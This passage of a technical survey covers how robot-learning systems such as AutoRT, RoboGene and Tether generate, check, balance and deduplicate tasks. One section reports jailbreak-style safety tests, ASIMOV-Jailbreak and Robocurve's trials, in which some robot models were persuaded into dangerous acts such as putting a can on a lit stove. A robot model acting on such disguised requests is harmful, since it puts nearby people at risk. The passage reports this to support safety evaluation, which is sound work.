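A fourth call, the refiner, rewrites the task using the three analyses. It must fix names first, then physical problems, and only then make the task more novel. For physical problems, its prompt recommends moving objects or reordering the steps before replacing anything.

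This order gives feasibility priority over variety, but it also means the refiner may add a rarer skill or a tool after it has dealt with the plausibility critic's objections. In the printed algorithm, the revised task then goes to a person without returning to the critics. The refiner's prompt includes an instruction to do a final consistency check, but the model does this in the same call that makes the changes.

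Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of self-reflection by removing the critics and the refinement loop and keeping the rest of the system. The scores for clarity and logical validity are averages of judgements by human evaluators and by Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. Physical feasibility is the success rate when people attempt each task five times by teleoperation.

| Measure | Without self-reflection | Full RoboGene |
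|---|---|---|
| Task clarity | 0.830 | 0.991 |
| Logical validity | 0.769 | 0.993 |
| Physical feasibility | 0.972 | 0.990 |
| Skill coverage | 0.763 | 0.915 |

Logical validity, which measures whether a task makes sense in its setting, improved the most. Physical feasibility improved much less because it was already high. The two scores can differ because a teleoperator may be able to complete a task that makes no sense in its setting. When the researchers instead removed the system's memory of operators' feedback, feasibility fell to 0.850. This suggests that critics reading only a task's description miss physical problems that people discover when they try the task.

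Skill coverage improved as well, so checking tasks does not have to reduce variety. AutoRT's checker wrongly rejected 12% of the acceptable proposals in ordinary scenes, whereas RoboGene can fix the faulty part of a proposal and keep the rest. RoboGene takes more computation because each task needs three critic calls and a refiner call, while AutoRT checks a whole list in one call.

The scores can't be converted into recall or a leak rate, because they measure the finished tasks, not the critics' decisions. They are also weak evidence that a task is safe. The plausibility critic has detailed criteria for impossible tasks but none for tasks that could hurt someone. The safety section of the proposer's prompt specifies moderate force and no high-impact movements, mainly to protect the hardware. RoboGene's object library includes a claw hammer and medical alcohol, so a task could get full marks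 on every measure in the table and still be unsafe near a child.

Ordinary software can do part of this process without a language model. It can compare object names with an inventory exactly, and it will give the same answer every time. A developer could reserve the model for questions that need judgement, such as whether a bottle needs a second hand to hold it.

### Errors in the scene description

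AutoRT's checker receives the proposed tasks but not the camera image or the written scene description. Suppose the vision-language model mistakes a sleeping kitten for a soft toy, and the task proposer writes "pick up the toy". The task breaks S1, but the checker can't detect this from the wording. One of the worked examples even accepts picking up a toy.

An invented object in the description usually only wastes time, because the scripted pick ends the episode if it cannot find the object. A missing hazard is more serious. If the description leaves out a knife lying next to a cup, neither the proposer nor the checker has the information needed to identify "pick up the cup" as dangerous.

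Giving the checker the scene description would help it catch tasks that contradict the description, but not errors in the description itself, because both models would rely on the same faulty text. Suppose 100 proposed tasks are dangerous, but the description leaves out the hazard in 20 of them. A checker that catches 90% of the described hazards would reject 72 of the 100. A perfect checker would reject 80, and better rules could not raise that number.

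To go further, the checker needs its own view of the scene. It could examine the camera image, preferably with a different vision-language model from the one that wrote the description. A second photograph from another angle would also help, because both models can miss a knife hidden behind a cup.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the other slices may cover. This works only if the holes are in different places, and a proposer and a checker that depend on the same description share some holes. A force limit on the arm does not depend on that description, so it can still reduce the harm if both models are wrong.

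Better perception alone isn't enough, however. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarizes results from AGENTSAFE, a 2025 benchmark with 1,350 hazardous tasks that tests perception, planning and execution separately. Some models that perceived hazards well still rejected almost none of the dangerous instructions. Tests of a checker therefore need to cover its decisions as well as its ability to name the objects in a picture.

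### Newer robot safety tests

AutoRT's results come from older models, and newer ones are probably better at recognizing dangerous tasks. But most robot safety tests measure how a model responds to a person's instructions. When a robot proposes its own tasks, usually no person is giving instructions, and the checker mostly has to catch another model's mistakes.

Models did poorly on earlier benchmarks even when the instructions were plain. SafeAgentBench, from 2024, has 750 tasks in simulated homes, 450 of them hazardous. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, models rejected only 5% to 10% of the hazardous instructions. The same survey finds that robot benchmarks still rely mainly on household simulators, which leave out much of the clutter and poor lighting of a real building.

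ASIMOV-Agentic is the 2026 test closest to AutoRT's checker. It belongs to the same series as the benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. It appeared in July, the same month Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's new robot models in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. One of these models, Gemini Robotics ER 2, reasons about a scene and can direct a separate vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned controller like RT-2.

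Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes ASIMOV-Agentic as a test of whether a model can safely direct a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The directing model has to enforce safety constraints, monitor the surroundings, judge whether a task is physically possible and ask a person for clarification. AutoRT's checker also had to enforce constraints and judge feasibility, but ASIMOV-Agentic requires the model to keep watching after the task begins.

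Google also reports significant gains for ER 2 on two other tests, one of whether the model respects physical constraints when it reasons about a task and one of whether it detects people nearby. In a demonstration, the model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. These abilities could prevent an injury even if a bad task passed the checker, but the tests don't measure how often bad tasks pass.

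Google DeepMind's model card (2026) adds that ER 2 complies with Gemini's safety policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash does. Those policies cover harmful content that a model might generate, so complying with them is weak evidence about which tasks a robot will choose.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 along with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open test of whether a model refuses disguised unsafe requests. Press reports give different results. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of the attempts, compared with 82% for ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5% for the same two models on 1,500 prompts.

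The two reports may describe different subsets or scoring methods, but neither explains the difference. In both reports, the failure rate fell by a factor of more than 20. The figures come from the company, and Infobae notes that nobody outside it has verified them.

Resistance of this kind is similar to recall, because it measures the share of unsafe requests the model refuses. It does not include the false rejection rate, so a model that refused every request would score 100% and collect no data. In IS-Bench, a 2025 benchmark with 161 simulated household scenes, prompting models to reason about safety made them safer but reduced the number of tasks they completed.

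Google DeepMind also tested how safely Gemini Robotics 2.5 carries out tasks. According to Infobae, a new method that reviews the robot's reasoning while it moves increased safe completion by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. Without the starting rates, these figures don't show how many attempts were still unsafe. They also measure how safely a robot performs a task that someone has already chosen.

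Outside tests have been less encouraging. Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots under real conditions, gave AI-controlled robots dangerous instructions. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that the robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of the tests, and in 88% when the researchers degraded the camera images.

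Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد*, which cites the Telegraph, gives the same percentages but describes them as the share of tests in which a robot could be persuaded to do something dangerous. It adds that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab a baby doll but did put a can on a lit stove and a tool in a toaster.

Both accounts are second-hand, and Robocurve's tests, like ASIMOV-Jailbreak, began with a human instruction. But the effect of poor images also matters for self-proposed tasks, because AutoRT's cameras sometimes recorded blurred images without any tampering. If a model's safety depends this heavily on clear images, a laboratory should measure its checker's recall on the images its robots actually record. It could also have the software discard blurred images before the model proposes anything.

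Many tests also allow only two answers, accept or refuse. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that these are too narrow to show how a robot responds to risk, and its benchmark also tests whether the robot should recover by itself or hand control to a person. AutoRT's checker had a limited version of this choice, since it could assign a task to teleoperation but could not mark one as doubtful. A third answer, such as "ask a person whether the bottle is open", would let a checker hold back an uncertain task without discarding it or sending it to the robot.

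## Quotas for task categories, objects and skills

AutoRT's checker checks tasks against a fixed set of rules, so it will accept "pick up the cup" no matter how often the task has already been proposed. To address this kind of repetition, a quota system counts how often each category, object or skill has come up and uses the counts to limit or direct what the task proposer writes next.

### Ceilings, floors and least-frequently-used sampling

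Under a ceiling, the task proposer chooses freely until a category reaches its maximum, and then it has to choose another category.

```
allowed = categories with count below the ceiling
if allowed is empty: stop and add new categories
category = proposer's choice from allowed
count[category] = count[category] + 1
```

A floor is a minimum that every category must reach by the end of a batch. The software can let the proposer choose freely until the rounds left, including the current one, are just enough to make up the shortfall.

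```
shortfall = sum over categories of max(0, floor - count[category])
if rounds_left <= shortfall:
    allowed = categories with count below the floor
else:
    allowed = all categories
category = proposer's choice from allowed
count[category] = count[category] + 1
```

Least-frequently-used sampling has no fixed limit. The software always takes the category with the lowest count, and the proposer only writes the task.

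```
lowest = smallest count of any category
category = first category in the list with count equal to lowest
count[category] = count[category] + 1
```

In this invented example, a task proposer has ten rounds and three categories: picking, wiping and opening. Without a quota, it would choose picking eight times. When a quota blocks its choice, it chooses wiping over opening.

| Round | No quota | Ceiling of 4 | Floor of 2 | Least frequently used |
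|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick | Pick | Pick | Pick |
| 2 | Pick | Pick | Pick | Wipe |
| 3 | Pick | Pick | Pick | Open |
| 4 | Wipe | Wipe | Wipe | Pick |
| 5 | Pick | Pick | Pick | Wipe |
| 6 | Pick | Wipe | Pick | Open |
| 7 | Pick | Wipe | Pick | Pick |
| 8 | Open | Open | Open | Wipe |
| 9 | Pick | Wipe | Wipe | Open |
| 10 | Pick | Open | Open | Pick |
| Pick / wipe / open | 8 / 1 / 1 | 4 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 2 / 2 | 4 / 3 / 3 |

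The ceiling halved the number of picking tasks, but most of the freed rounds went to wiping, the proposer's second choice. With a ceiling of five, opening would have stayed at one task. The floor guarantees tasks in every category, but it leaves picking with more than half the rounds and requires the batch length to be known in advance. Least-frequently-used sampling gives the most even result and can run indefinitely, but it overrides the proposer even when the proposer's choice is justified, such as when a scene has nothing to open.

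### A ceiling of 50 episodes

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, applied a ceiling when collecting about 500 hours of teleoperation. They used the data to train DreamZero, an NVIDIA robot controller that predicts video of what will happen next together with the robot's movements. People chose the tasks, but the same rule could apply if a language model chose them.

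Each day, the teleoperators received a printed sheet of tasks for their area, such as a kitchen or a checkout counter. They chose three tasks per episode and did them one after another, which took about five minutes in total. At the end of the day, they logged how often they had done each task. Once a task had appeared in 50 episodes, the team removed it from the sheet. The operators had an incentive to propose new tasks, and they needed to do so as old tasks were removed.

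The dataset has about 7,200 episodes. If each one contained three tasks and the ceiling of 50 episodes per task held, the operators would have needed at least 432 different tasks. The ceiling probably did not hold exactly, because the counts changed only once a day. A task with 48 episodes in the morning could pass 50 by noon and stay on the sheet until evening. A fleet that runs without people could overshoot further, so its software should update the count after every episode.

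Ye and colleagues compared a model trained on 500 hours of diverse data with one trained on 500 hours of repetitive data, which covered 70 tasks with many demonstrations of each and similar object positions. On easy pick-and-place tasks, the model trained on diverse data averaged 50% task progress and the other averaged 33%, with standard errors of about 6 and 4 percentage points. This supports the aim of the ceiling but does not test the ceiling by itself, because the datasets differed in how the operators arranged the objects as well as in the number of tasks.

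A ceiling can also remove repetition that a robot needs. In the same set of experiments, two vision-language-action models trained on the diverse data made no progress. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their preference for breadth may leave too few demonstrations of precise work such as inserting a key. Ahn and colleagues report a similar problem with AutoRT, whose varied data contained few examples of each task and was harder to learn from. A single ceiling for every task is therefore hard to justify, because fifty episodes may be enough for putting a cup on a shelf but too few for threading a needle.

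### Tether's count of successful demonstrations

Some laboratories know which tasks they want and need a certain number of good recordings of each. *Autonomous Functional Play with Correspondence-Driven Trajectory Warping* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Tether, a system for this purpose. It adapts a few human demonstrations to new object positions, and the robot practises with little supervision. In the main experiment, one arm's six tasks involved moving a toy pineapple between a table, a shelf and a bowl, and moving the bowl between the table and the shelf.

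Tether counts successes and gives tasks with fewer successes a better chance of selection. It does this with a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities. If task *i* has *nᵢ* successes, its probability is

*pᵢ* = e^(−*nᵢ*) / Σⱼ e^(−*nⱼ*).

If three tasks have two, three and five successes, their probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the counts, so counts of 102, 103 and 105 give the same result. Without scaling, the formula behaves much like least-frequently-used sampling, but it still occasionally picks a task with slightly more successes.

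The selected task may not be possible yet. For example, the robot cannot move the bowl from the shelf to the table if the bowl is already on the table. In that case, a vision-language model plans a sequence of tasks that ends with the selected one. The robot attempts only the first task in the plan, and then the system looks at the scene again and selects a task. The researchers checked these plans by hand and found that 95.2% were feasible.

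Over about 26 hours, the robot made 1,946 attempts and succeeded 1,085 times. Each task ended with between 141 and 202 successful recordings, compared with about 181 for an even split. The researchers did not run the system without the weighting, so its effect is unknown. The counts might have been somewhat balanced without it, since the robot has to take a pineapple off the shelf before it can put it there again.

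Counting successes instead of attempts makes sense when only successful recordings are useful, and it automatically gives hard tasks more practice. But the software then needs to recognise success reliably. Tether used a vision-language model that compared images from before and after each attempt. The model missed about 10% of the real successes, and 1.6% of the successes it reported were failures. If it missed successes more often on one task than on another, the quota would give that task too many attempts.

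### RoboGene's sampling step

DreamZero's operators kept adding to their list of tasks, while Tether's designers fixed theirs at six. RoboGene writes new tasks from fixed lists of 8 scenarios, 1,137 objects and 118 skills. The scenarios are domestic, education, industry, kitchen, laboratory, medical, office and retail. The skills are actions such as wiping, sorting, folding and scooping. Every scenario, object and skill has its own counter, which starts at zero.

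Zhang and colleagues describe a cycle with these steps:

1. The software selects the least-used scenario.
2. A text encoder, a model that produces embeddings, compares each object with the description of the scenario. The software keeps only objects with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
3. From these, it takes a fixed number of the least-used objects as candidates. It selects candidate skills in the same way.
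4. The scenario and both lists of candidates go into the prompt, and a language model writes a task from them.
5. After the critics and the refiner have revised the task, a person verifies it. If the task passes, the software adds one to the counters. If not, the counters stay the same.

The relevance threshold in step 2 prevents combinations such as folding a microwave in a factory. The researchers set it using scenario-object pairs that people had labelled. A higher threshold would make the tasks more sensible but exclude more unusual pairings, some of which are useful. The threshold can also override the quota, because an object that scores below 0.7 for all eight scenarios can never become a candidate, however low its count.

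In step 3, the software could instead pick one object and one skill and require the model to use both. This would spread use more evenly but produce more nonsensical tasks, since the least-used object and the least-used skill may be unrelated. With a set of candidates, the model can choose a sensible combination. If the objects are a bandage, a first-aid kit and a bottle of medical alcohol, and the skills are "open", "fold" and "pour", the model can write a task about opening the kit and leave the rest. The unused items keep their low counts and are likely to be candidates again the next time the medical scenario comes up.

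The counters stay consistent with the dataset when they are updated only after a person verifies each task. If every draft counted, a skill could look well used even though reviewers had rejected all its tasks.

### Coverage in 900 tasks

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 900 tasks per source, RoboGene had the highest coverage and physical feasibility.

| Source of tasks | Object coverage | Skill coverage | Physical feasibility |
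|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 21.5% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
| Human designers | 35.8% | 17.7% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 25.4% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.7% | 24.6% | 67.9% |
| RoboGene | 63.2% | 91.5% | 99.0% |

RoboGene used 719 distinct objects, about twice as many as GPT-4o, and 108 of the 118 skills. No single skill made up as much as 5% of its total, whereas picking and placing dominated the human-designed set. The human designers covered the fewest skills of all, although their tasks were nearly always feasible. They also favoured homes and kitchens and neglected industrial and medical settings, where they found it hard to imagine tasks. No scenario accounted for more than 20% of RoboGene's tasks.

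Working through a list of scenarios, objects and skills is not enough to produce good tasks. The rule-based program, which combined them mechanically, reached almost twice the skill coverage of GPT-4o, but it also produced tasks like "cooking a wrench", and more than half of the attempts at its tasks failed.

RoboGene still left out 418 objects, or 37% of its library. Its printed example tasks use two to four objects each, so 900 tasks should have had room for all 1,137. Some objects may have failed the relevance test in every scenario, and the model may never have selected others that passed. Separate runs may also have contributed, because the published algorithm takes one type of robot and starts every counter at zero. If the researchers ran it separately for single-arm, dual-arm and mobile robots, each run would have had no record of the objects used in the others. A laboratory with several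 robots should share the counters if it wants even coverage across the whole dataset, and keep them separate if it wants even coverage for each robot.

### The contribution of least-frequently-used sampling

RoboGene's critics and its memory of human feedback also contribute to its coverage. To separate these effects, the researchers ran a version without least-frequently-used sampling. Another version gave a language model randomly drawn objects and skills in balanced proportions, without critics or memory.

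| Version | Object coverage | Skill coverage | Physical feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RoboGene | 63.2% | 91.5% | 99.0% |
| Without least-frequently-used sampling | 44.9% | 50.0% | 98.7% |
| Balanced random sampling and a language model | 46.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% |

Removing least-frequently-used sampling lowered object coverage by 18 percentage points and skill coverage by more than 41 points, while feasibility hardly changed. In this system, the quota made the tasks more varied without making them harder to carry out. Without it, the system still covered more skills than GPT-4o alone, probably because one of the critics flags common skills.

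The random version's coverage is surprisingly low. If it also produced 900 tasks, almost all of the 118 skills should have been candidates at some point, so the language model must have left many of them unused or written skill names that did not match the list. This may explain why selecting skills by usage count works better than selecting them at random. A counter based on actual use keeps offering skipped skills until the model uses them, whereas each random draw gives the model other familiar skills to choose instead.

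The 51.3% feasibility is well below the 74.7% that GPT-4o achieved when it could choose freely from the full lists, so requiring a model to use unfamiliar items may well produce more impossible tasks. But the version that scored 51.3% lacked the critics and the memory as well as the counters, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether it kept the relevance threshold. They also did not test least-frequently-used sampling on its own, without either the critics or the memory. A laboratory that adds only counters to a language model therefore shouldn't expect 99% feasibility, and the result could be closer to 51%.

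### Effect on trained robots

To test whether coverage leads to better robots, the researchers took tasks from four sources: human designers, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and RoboGene. They removed tasks they could not set up, such as those with missing objects, then selected 150 single-arm and 150 dual-arm tasks from each source. Operators recorded 15 demonstrations of every task, or 4,500 per source, and the researchers used each set to pre-train a copy of π₀, a vision-language-action model.

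Each copy then received 50 demonstrations of each of five new dual-arm tasks: grilling skewers, hanging cups, building with blocks, lubricating gears and weighing a beaker. The main test introduced new objects, backgrounds, distracting items, lighting or instructions. For each combination of task and change, the robots made three runs of 20 trials, for a total of 1,500 trials per source. A smaller test without these changes used 20 trials per task, or 100 per source.

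| Source of pre-training tasks | Success with changed conditions | Success without changes |
|---|---|---|
| Human designers | 19.0% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.8% | 35% |
| RoboGene | 40.2% | 48% |

With changed conditions, the robot pre-trained on RoboGene's tasks succeeded more than twice as often as the one pre-trained on human-designed tasks (40.2% against 19.0%). It did better on all five tasks, with the largest relative gap in building with blocks (25% against 2%) and the smallest in grilling skewers (67% against 42%). Without the changes, it led by only ten percentage points, which could be due to chance with 100 trials per source. Variety in the pre-training tasks seems to have helped mostly with unfamiliar conditions.

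All the sources had the same number of demonstrations and included only tasks that people could carry out, so neither the quantity of data nor wasted attempts can explain the gap. The 95% confidence intervals for the main test are 37.7% to 42.7% for RoboGene and 17.1% to 21.1% for human designers. They account for chance variation between trials, but not for variation from using another sample of 300 tasks or repeating the pre-training.

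The experiment tested RoboGene as a whole. The researchers did not pre-train a robot on tasks from the version without least-frequently-used sampling, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the quota. Among the other three task sources, wider coverage also did not always go with better performance. Human designers used fewer skills than either language model, yet the robot trained on their tasks did slightly better.

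### Limits of the list

A quota can only balance the categories, objects and skills already on its list. RoboGene could reach 100% skill coverage without proposing an action outside its 118 skills. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation, since people have to add new objects and skills by hand, and suggest that later versions could expand the lists from robot logs and scene observations. DreamZero's operators partly avoided the problem because retiring a task forced them to think of another. Similarly, software could prompt a language model for new categories each time one reached its limit, although someone would have to check that the new category wasn't an old one under another name.

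The categories may also be too coarse to show repetition. Ye and colleagues describe their tasks as coarse, with "tidy up" as a typical example. Fifty episodes of tidying could involve 50 different messes or the same three cups each time. In their project, people worked in 22 varied environments, so the episodes probably differed a good deal, but a robot in front of one table could use up its whole quota on nearly identical episodes.

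Categories that are too fine let near-duplicate tasks count as new ones. RoboGene's library names many objects by colour, and one of its example tasks uses a "White cup" and a "Black cup". The counters record these as different objects, so a task with the black cup counts as progress even if it is otherwise identical to an earlier one. The human designers fell back on the same kind of small substitution.

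RoboGene also counts objects and skills separately. If ten tasks use a cup, a jug, the skill "pour" and the skill "wipe" five times each, the counts are balanced whether the robot tried all four combinations or only poured from the jug and wiped the cup. The formula in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* avoids this problem by counting object-skill pairs. With RoboGene's library, though, there would be 134,166 pairs, many of them meaningless, and 900 tasks could cover only a small percentage of them. A compromise would be to count pairs for the most common objects, and to count objects and skills separately for the rest.

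### Categories that stay empty

Least-frequently-used sampling can get stuck when it counts only accepted tasks. Suppose cutting replaces opening in the earlier example with ten rounds, and the checker always rejects cutting because the robot may not touch sharp objects. Picking and wiping get one task each in the first two rounds. Cutting then has the lowest count, so the software requests it in the third round. The checker rejects the task and the count stays at zero, so the software keeps requesting cutting and the last eight rounds produce no accepted tasks.

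RoboGene's published algorithm has this weakness in how it chooses scenarios. If people rejected every medical task, the medical counter would stop rising and the software would keep choosing the medical scenario. Its memory of human feedback makes this less likely, because later drafts can avoid earlier mistakes, but that doesn't help if the laboratory has no suitable equipment or forbids the whole category. A bad object does less damage because it takes up only one place among the candidates.

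Tether's formula has a similar problem. If five tasks have five successes each and a sixth is impossible, the sixth has about a 97% chance of being selected. Liang and colleagues avoided this by choosing tasks that the robot could already do from ten demonstrations each, and by making sure each task left the scene ready for another.

Counting attempts instead of accepted tasks would prevent the deadlock. In the example, picking would get four rounds, wiping three and cutting three, producing seven accepted tasks. But the counts would no longer show how many tasks of each category are in the dataset. Keeping both counts and suspending a category after several rejections in a row is better. Suspending after two rejections would yield eight accepted tasks in the example, four of picking and four of wiping. A person should then review the suspended category, because a rule might be stricter than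 intended.

### Scenes without the wanted object

A category can also stay empty because the object isn't there. AutoRT writes tasks only for what the camera sees, so a quota for plastic toys would achieve nothing in an office that has none. Ahn and colleagues scattered and swapped objects such as plastic toys and soda cans every day, which let AutoRT write tasks for objects the office would otherwise lack. Somebody had to carry the objects around, and the team did not measure how much the swaps increased variety.

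Counting how often each object has been used could make this work more efficient. AutoRT had no quota for objects, but a laboratory could print a list of the least-used ones each morning and put those out first. During the day, the software would apply the quota only to objects in view. If the camera showed a cup with 40 past uses, a sponge with 25 and a stapler with 12, the software would request a task with the stapler, even if a toy in a cupboard had never been used.

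The robot could also search for an object. AutoRT's map of each building can direct a robot to a place that matches a word such as "sponge", and that word could come from a quota. This works only for objects that were there when the team made the map, which excludes most objects that people swap every day.

RoboGene avoids the problem by starting from the list and specifying where each object should be. People then set up the scene to match the task, so the wanted object is always present. However, a person has to prepare every scene, whereas an AutoRT robot can drive up to a table.

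### Equal use and hazardous objects

A quota that aims for equal use of objects makes robots use potentially hazardous ones more often, a risk that coverage figures don't show. RoboGene's library includes a claw hammer, medical alcohol, a frying pan and an emergency stop switch. Without a quota, many such items are rarely used because people and language models both tend to choose familiar household tasks.

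GPT-4o set about 90% of the tasks it generated in homes, kitchens and offices, and only about 10% in the other five settings combined. If all eight settings came up equally often, industry, laboratories and medicine alone would account for 37.5%. Kitchens have hazards too, but heavy tools, chemicals and electrical parts are more common in those three settings.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 57 of the 1,137 objects (5%) are hazardous, each task uses two objects, and a language model without a quota picks a hazardous object 1% of the time. About 18 of 900 tasks would then involve a hazardous object. If a quota made the model use all objects equally, about 88 would. If half of the tasks with hazardous objects were unsuitable, a checker with 75% recall would miss about 11 unsuitable tasks with the quota and about two without it.

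It is unclear whether least-frequently-used sampling changed how often RoboGene proposed unsafe tasks, because Zhang and colleagues report only whether tasks were feasible, and a feasible task can still be unsafe. A laboratory could measure the effect by labeling tasks from the versions with and without this sampling as safe or unsafe before anyone corrects them.

### Separate limits for hazardous items

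The simplest remedy is to take any object that the robot constitution forbids off the list before counting starts. Coverage should then include only the permitted objects, so nobody has a reason to put forbidden ones back to improve the score.

Hazardous objects that the robot is allowed to handle need a separate cap on the whole group, because a limit on each object does very little. In the example above, 900 tasks with two objects each provide 1,800 uses, or about 1.6 per object. A limit of one use per hazardous object would allow 57 uses. A group cap of 1% of tasks would allow nine tasks, whichever hazardous objects they involved.

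The following procedure combines this ceiling with the other remedies:

```
candidates = objects in view, or relevant to the chosen scenario
remove objects that the rules forbid
remove objects under suspension after repeated rejections
if the share of hazardous tasks has reached its ceiling:
    remove hazardous objects
offer the least-used objects that remain
```

Under this procedure, if each of the nine tasks used one hazardous object, at most nine of the 57 would appear. Object coverage could then reach at most 95.8%, still far above RoboGene's 63.2%. A laboratory that wants more data on hazardous objects can raise the ceiling only for teleoperated episodes, in which a person controls the arm.

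Someone has to decide which objects are hazardous, and labeling objects individually is not always enough. A hammer is fairly safe when the robot puts it in a drawer but not when the robot hits a glass jar with it, and a harmless cup of water becomes dangerous above a power strip. Labeling object-skill pairs or pairs of objects would catch more of these hazards, but the number of labels rises quickly. A practical approach is to label single objects first and add pairs when the checker or a human reviewer finds a dangerous combination.

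## Removing near-duplicate tasks with embeddings

RoboGene's counters compare names from a list, so they treat a white cup and a black cup as different objects. Embeddings let software compare whole sentences instead. If a new task's embedding lies very close to that of an accepted task, the software can reject the new one as a near-duplicate.

### The filtering procedure

The filter keeps a store of accepted tasks with their embeddings. It handles each new task in four steps:

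1. A text encoder turns the task into an embedding, which the software scales to a length of 1.
2. The software calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and every stored one, and finds the nearest neighbours.
3. If the highest similarity reaches the threshold, the software rejects the task.
4. Otherwise, it accepts the task and adds the embedding to the store.

Comparing embeddings takes little computation. AutoRT's encoder produced 512 numbers per sentence, so comparing a new task with all of its roughly 6,650 distinct instructions would take about 3.4 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in milliseconds.

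Which tasks the software keeps depends on the order in which they arrive. Suppose the embedding of task B is 30 degrees from those of A and C, which are 60 degrees from each other. The cosine similarity is then 0.87 between B and either A or C, and 0.50 between A and C. With a threshold of 0.85, the software keeps both A and C if A arrives first, but only B if B arrives first.

Robots usually need several recordings of a task, and AutoRT's dataset has 11 to 12 episodes per instruction. Instead of discarding a near-duplicate, the software could therefore file it under the stored task and count it as another episode. A single quota could then apply to the whole group, so tasks with the white cup and the black cup would share it.

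### Six tasks as an example

In this example, the store starts empty and the threshold is 0.85. The similarity values are illustrative, and a real encoder would give different ones.

| New task | Nearest stored task | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the cup on the shelf | None | – | Accept |
| 2. Place the mug on the shelf | Task 1 | 0.91 | Reject |
| 3. Wipe the table with the sponge | Task 1 | 0.31 | Accept |
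| 4. Clean up the spill | Task 3 | 0.62 | Accept |
| 5. Pour water on the plant | Task 4 | 0.38 | Accept |
| 6. Pour water on the laptop | Task 5 | 0.88 | Reject |

The filter is right to reject the mug task if the laboratory doesn't need recordings of both a cup and a mug. It accepts task 4, although cleaning up a spill on the table may take the same wiping motion as task 3. It rejects task 6 only because the sentence resembles task 5. If the laptop task had come first and the checker had failed to reject it, the filter would have stored it and then rejected the harmless plant task.

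### Setting the threshold

The laboratory should choose its similarity threshold using pairs of tasks that people have labelled. For each of a few hundred proposals, the software finds the nearest stored task, and a person decides whether the proposal would add anything to the dataset. The laboratory can then count the errors at each possible threshold. The invented results below are for 200 proposals, 80 labelled as duplicates and 120 as distinct.

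| Threshold | Duplicates rejected | Distinct tasks rejected | Duplicates among tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 32 of 80 | 2 of 120 | 48 of 166 (29%) |
| 0.90 | 52 of 80 | 8 of 120 | 28 of 140 (20%) |
| 0.85 | 66 of 80 | 20 of 120 | 14 of 114 (12%) |
| 0.80 | 73 of 80 | 46 of 120 | 7 of 81 (9%) |

A high threshold lets through repeats that waste robot time, and a low one throws away useful tasks. If both errors are equally bad, 0.85 is the best of the four thresholds, with 34 errors. If losing a distinct task is three times as bad as keeping a duplicate, 0.90 is better.

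The harm from a filtering mistake depends on how the laboratory collects data. AutoRT's model proposed up to ten tasks at a time and the robot attempted only one, so losing a distinct task would usually matter little. But if the filter keeps rejecting the same kind of task, such as anything with a drawer, the dataset will lack that kind. Keeping a duplicate is more wasteful when a person has to teleoperate the robot than when the robot works unattended.

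Labelling random pairs would be misleading, because most are obviously unrelated and each new task must be compared with every stored task. Suppose a distinct task has an independent 0.1% chance of a false match with each stored task. The chance of at least one false match is then about 10% with 100 stored tasks and 63% with 1,000. A threshold that works in the first week can therefore reject too many distinct tasks as the store grows, so the laboratory should repeat the labelling from time to time.

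Existing datasets of commands can provide some labelled pairs. *DROM* (2026) describes a robot controller that uses embeddings to match spoken or written requests to skills. Its test set has 600 requests, each labelled with one of six skills. Requests with the same label are different ways of asking for the same skill. The skills include opening and closing a drawer, so the set also contains pairs with similar words and opposite actions.

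A threshold set for one purpose doesn't carry over to another. RoboGene's threshold of 0.7 also came from labelled pairs, but it tests whether an object suits a scenario. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) uses a threshold to require similarity, rather than to reject it as a duplicate filter does. Its language model splits a command into sub-tasks, and the software checks that each is similar enough to one a person has demonstrated. A laboratory could combine the two checks for a learned controller, accepting only tasks that are new but still close to something in the controller's training data. This wouldn't suit teleoperation, because the minimum similarity would exclude the unfamiliar tasks that are worth an operator's time.

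### Distance and cosine in AutoRT's results

AutoRT used embeddings to measure the variety of its tasks. It did not use them to reject any. Ahn and colleagues report the average straight-line distance between embeddings, which is easy to convert to cosine similarity when every embedding has a length of 1. For two such embeddings *a* and *b*,

*d*² = |*a* − *b*|² = |*a*|² + |*b*|² − 2*a*·*b* = 2 − 2 cos θ,

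where θ is the angle between them. The cosine is therefore 1 − *d*²/2. A distance of 0 gives a cosine of 1, and a distance of about 1.414 gives a cosine of 0.

The researchers compared AutoRT with three earlier robot datasets with human-designed tasks. They also tested two vision-language models, PaLI and FlexCap, on describing the same 70 random scenes.

| Source of tasks | Average distance | Approximate cosine |
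|---|---|---|
| Language Table | 0.988 | 0.51 |
| BC-Z | 1.070 | 0.43 |
| RT-1 | 1.073 | 0.42 |
| AutoRT with PaLI | 1.100 | 0.40 |
| AutoRT with FlexCap | 1.137 | 0.35 |
| Optimal | 1.414 | 0 |

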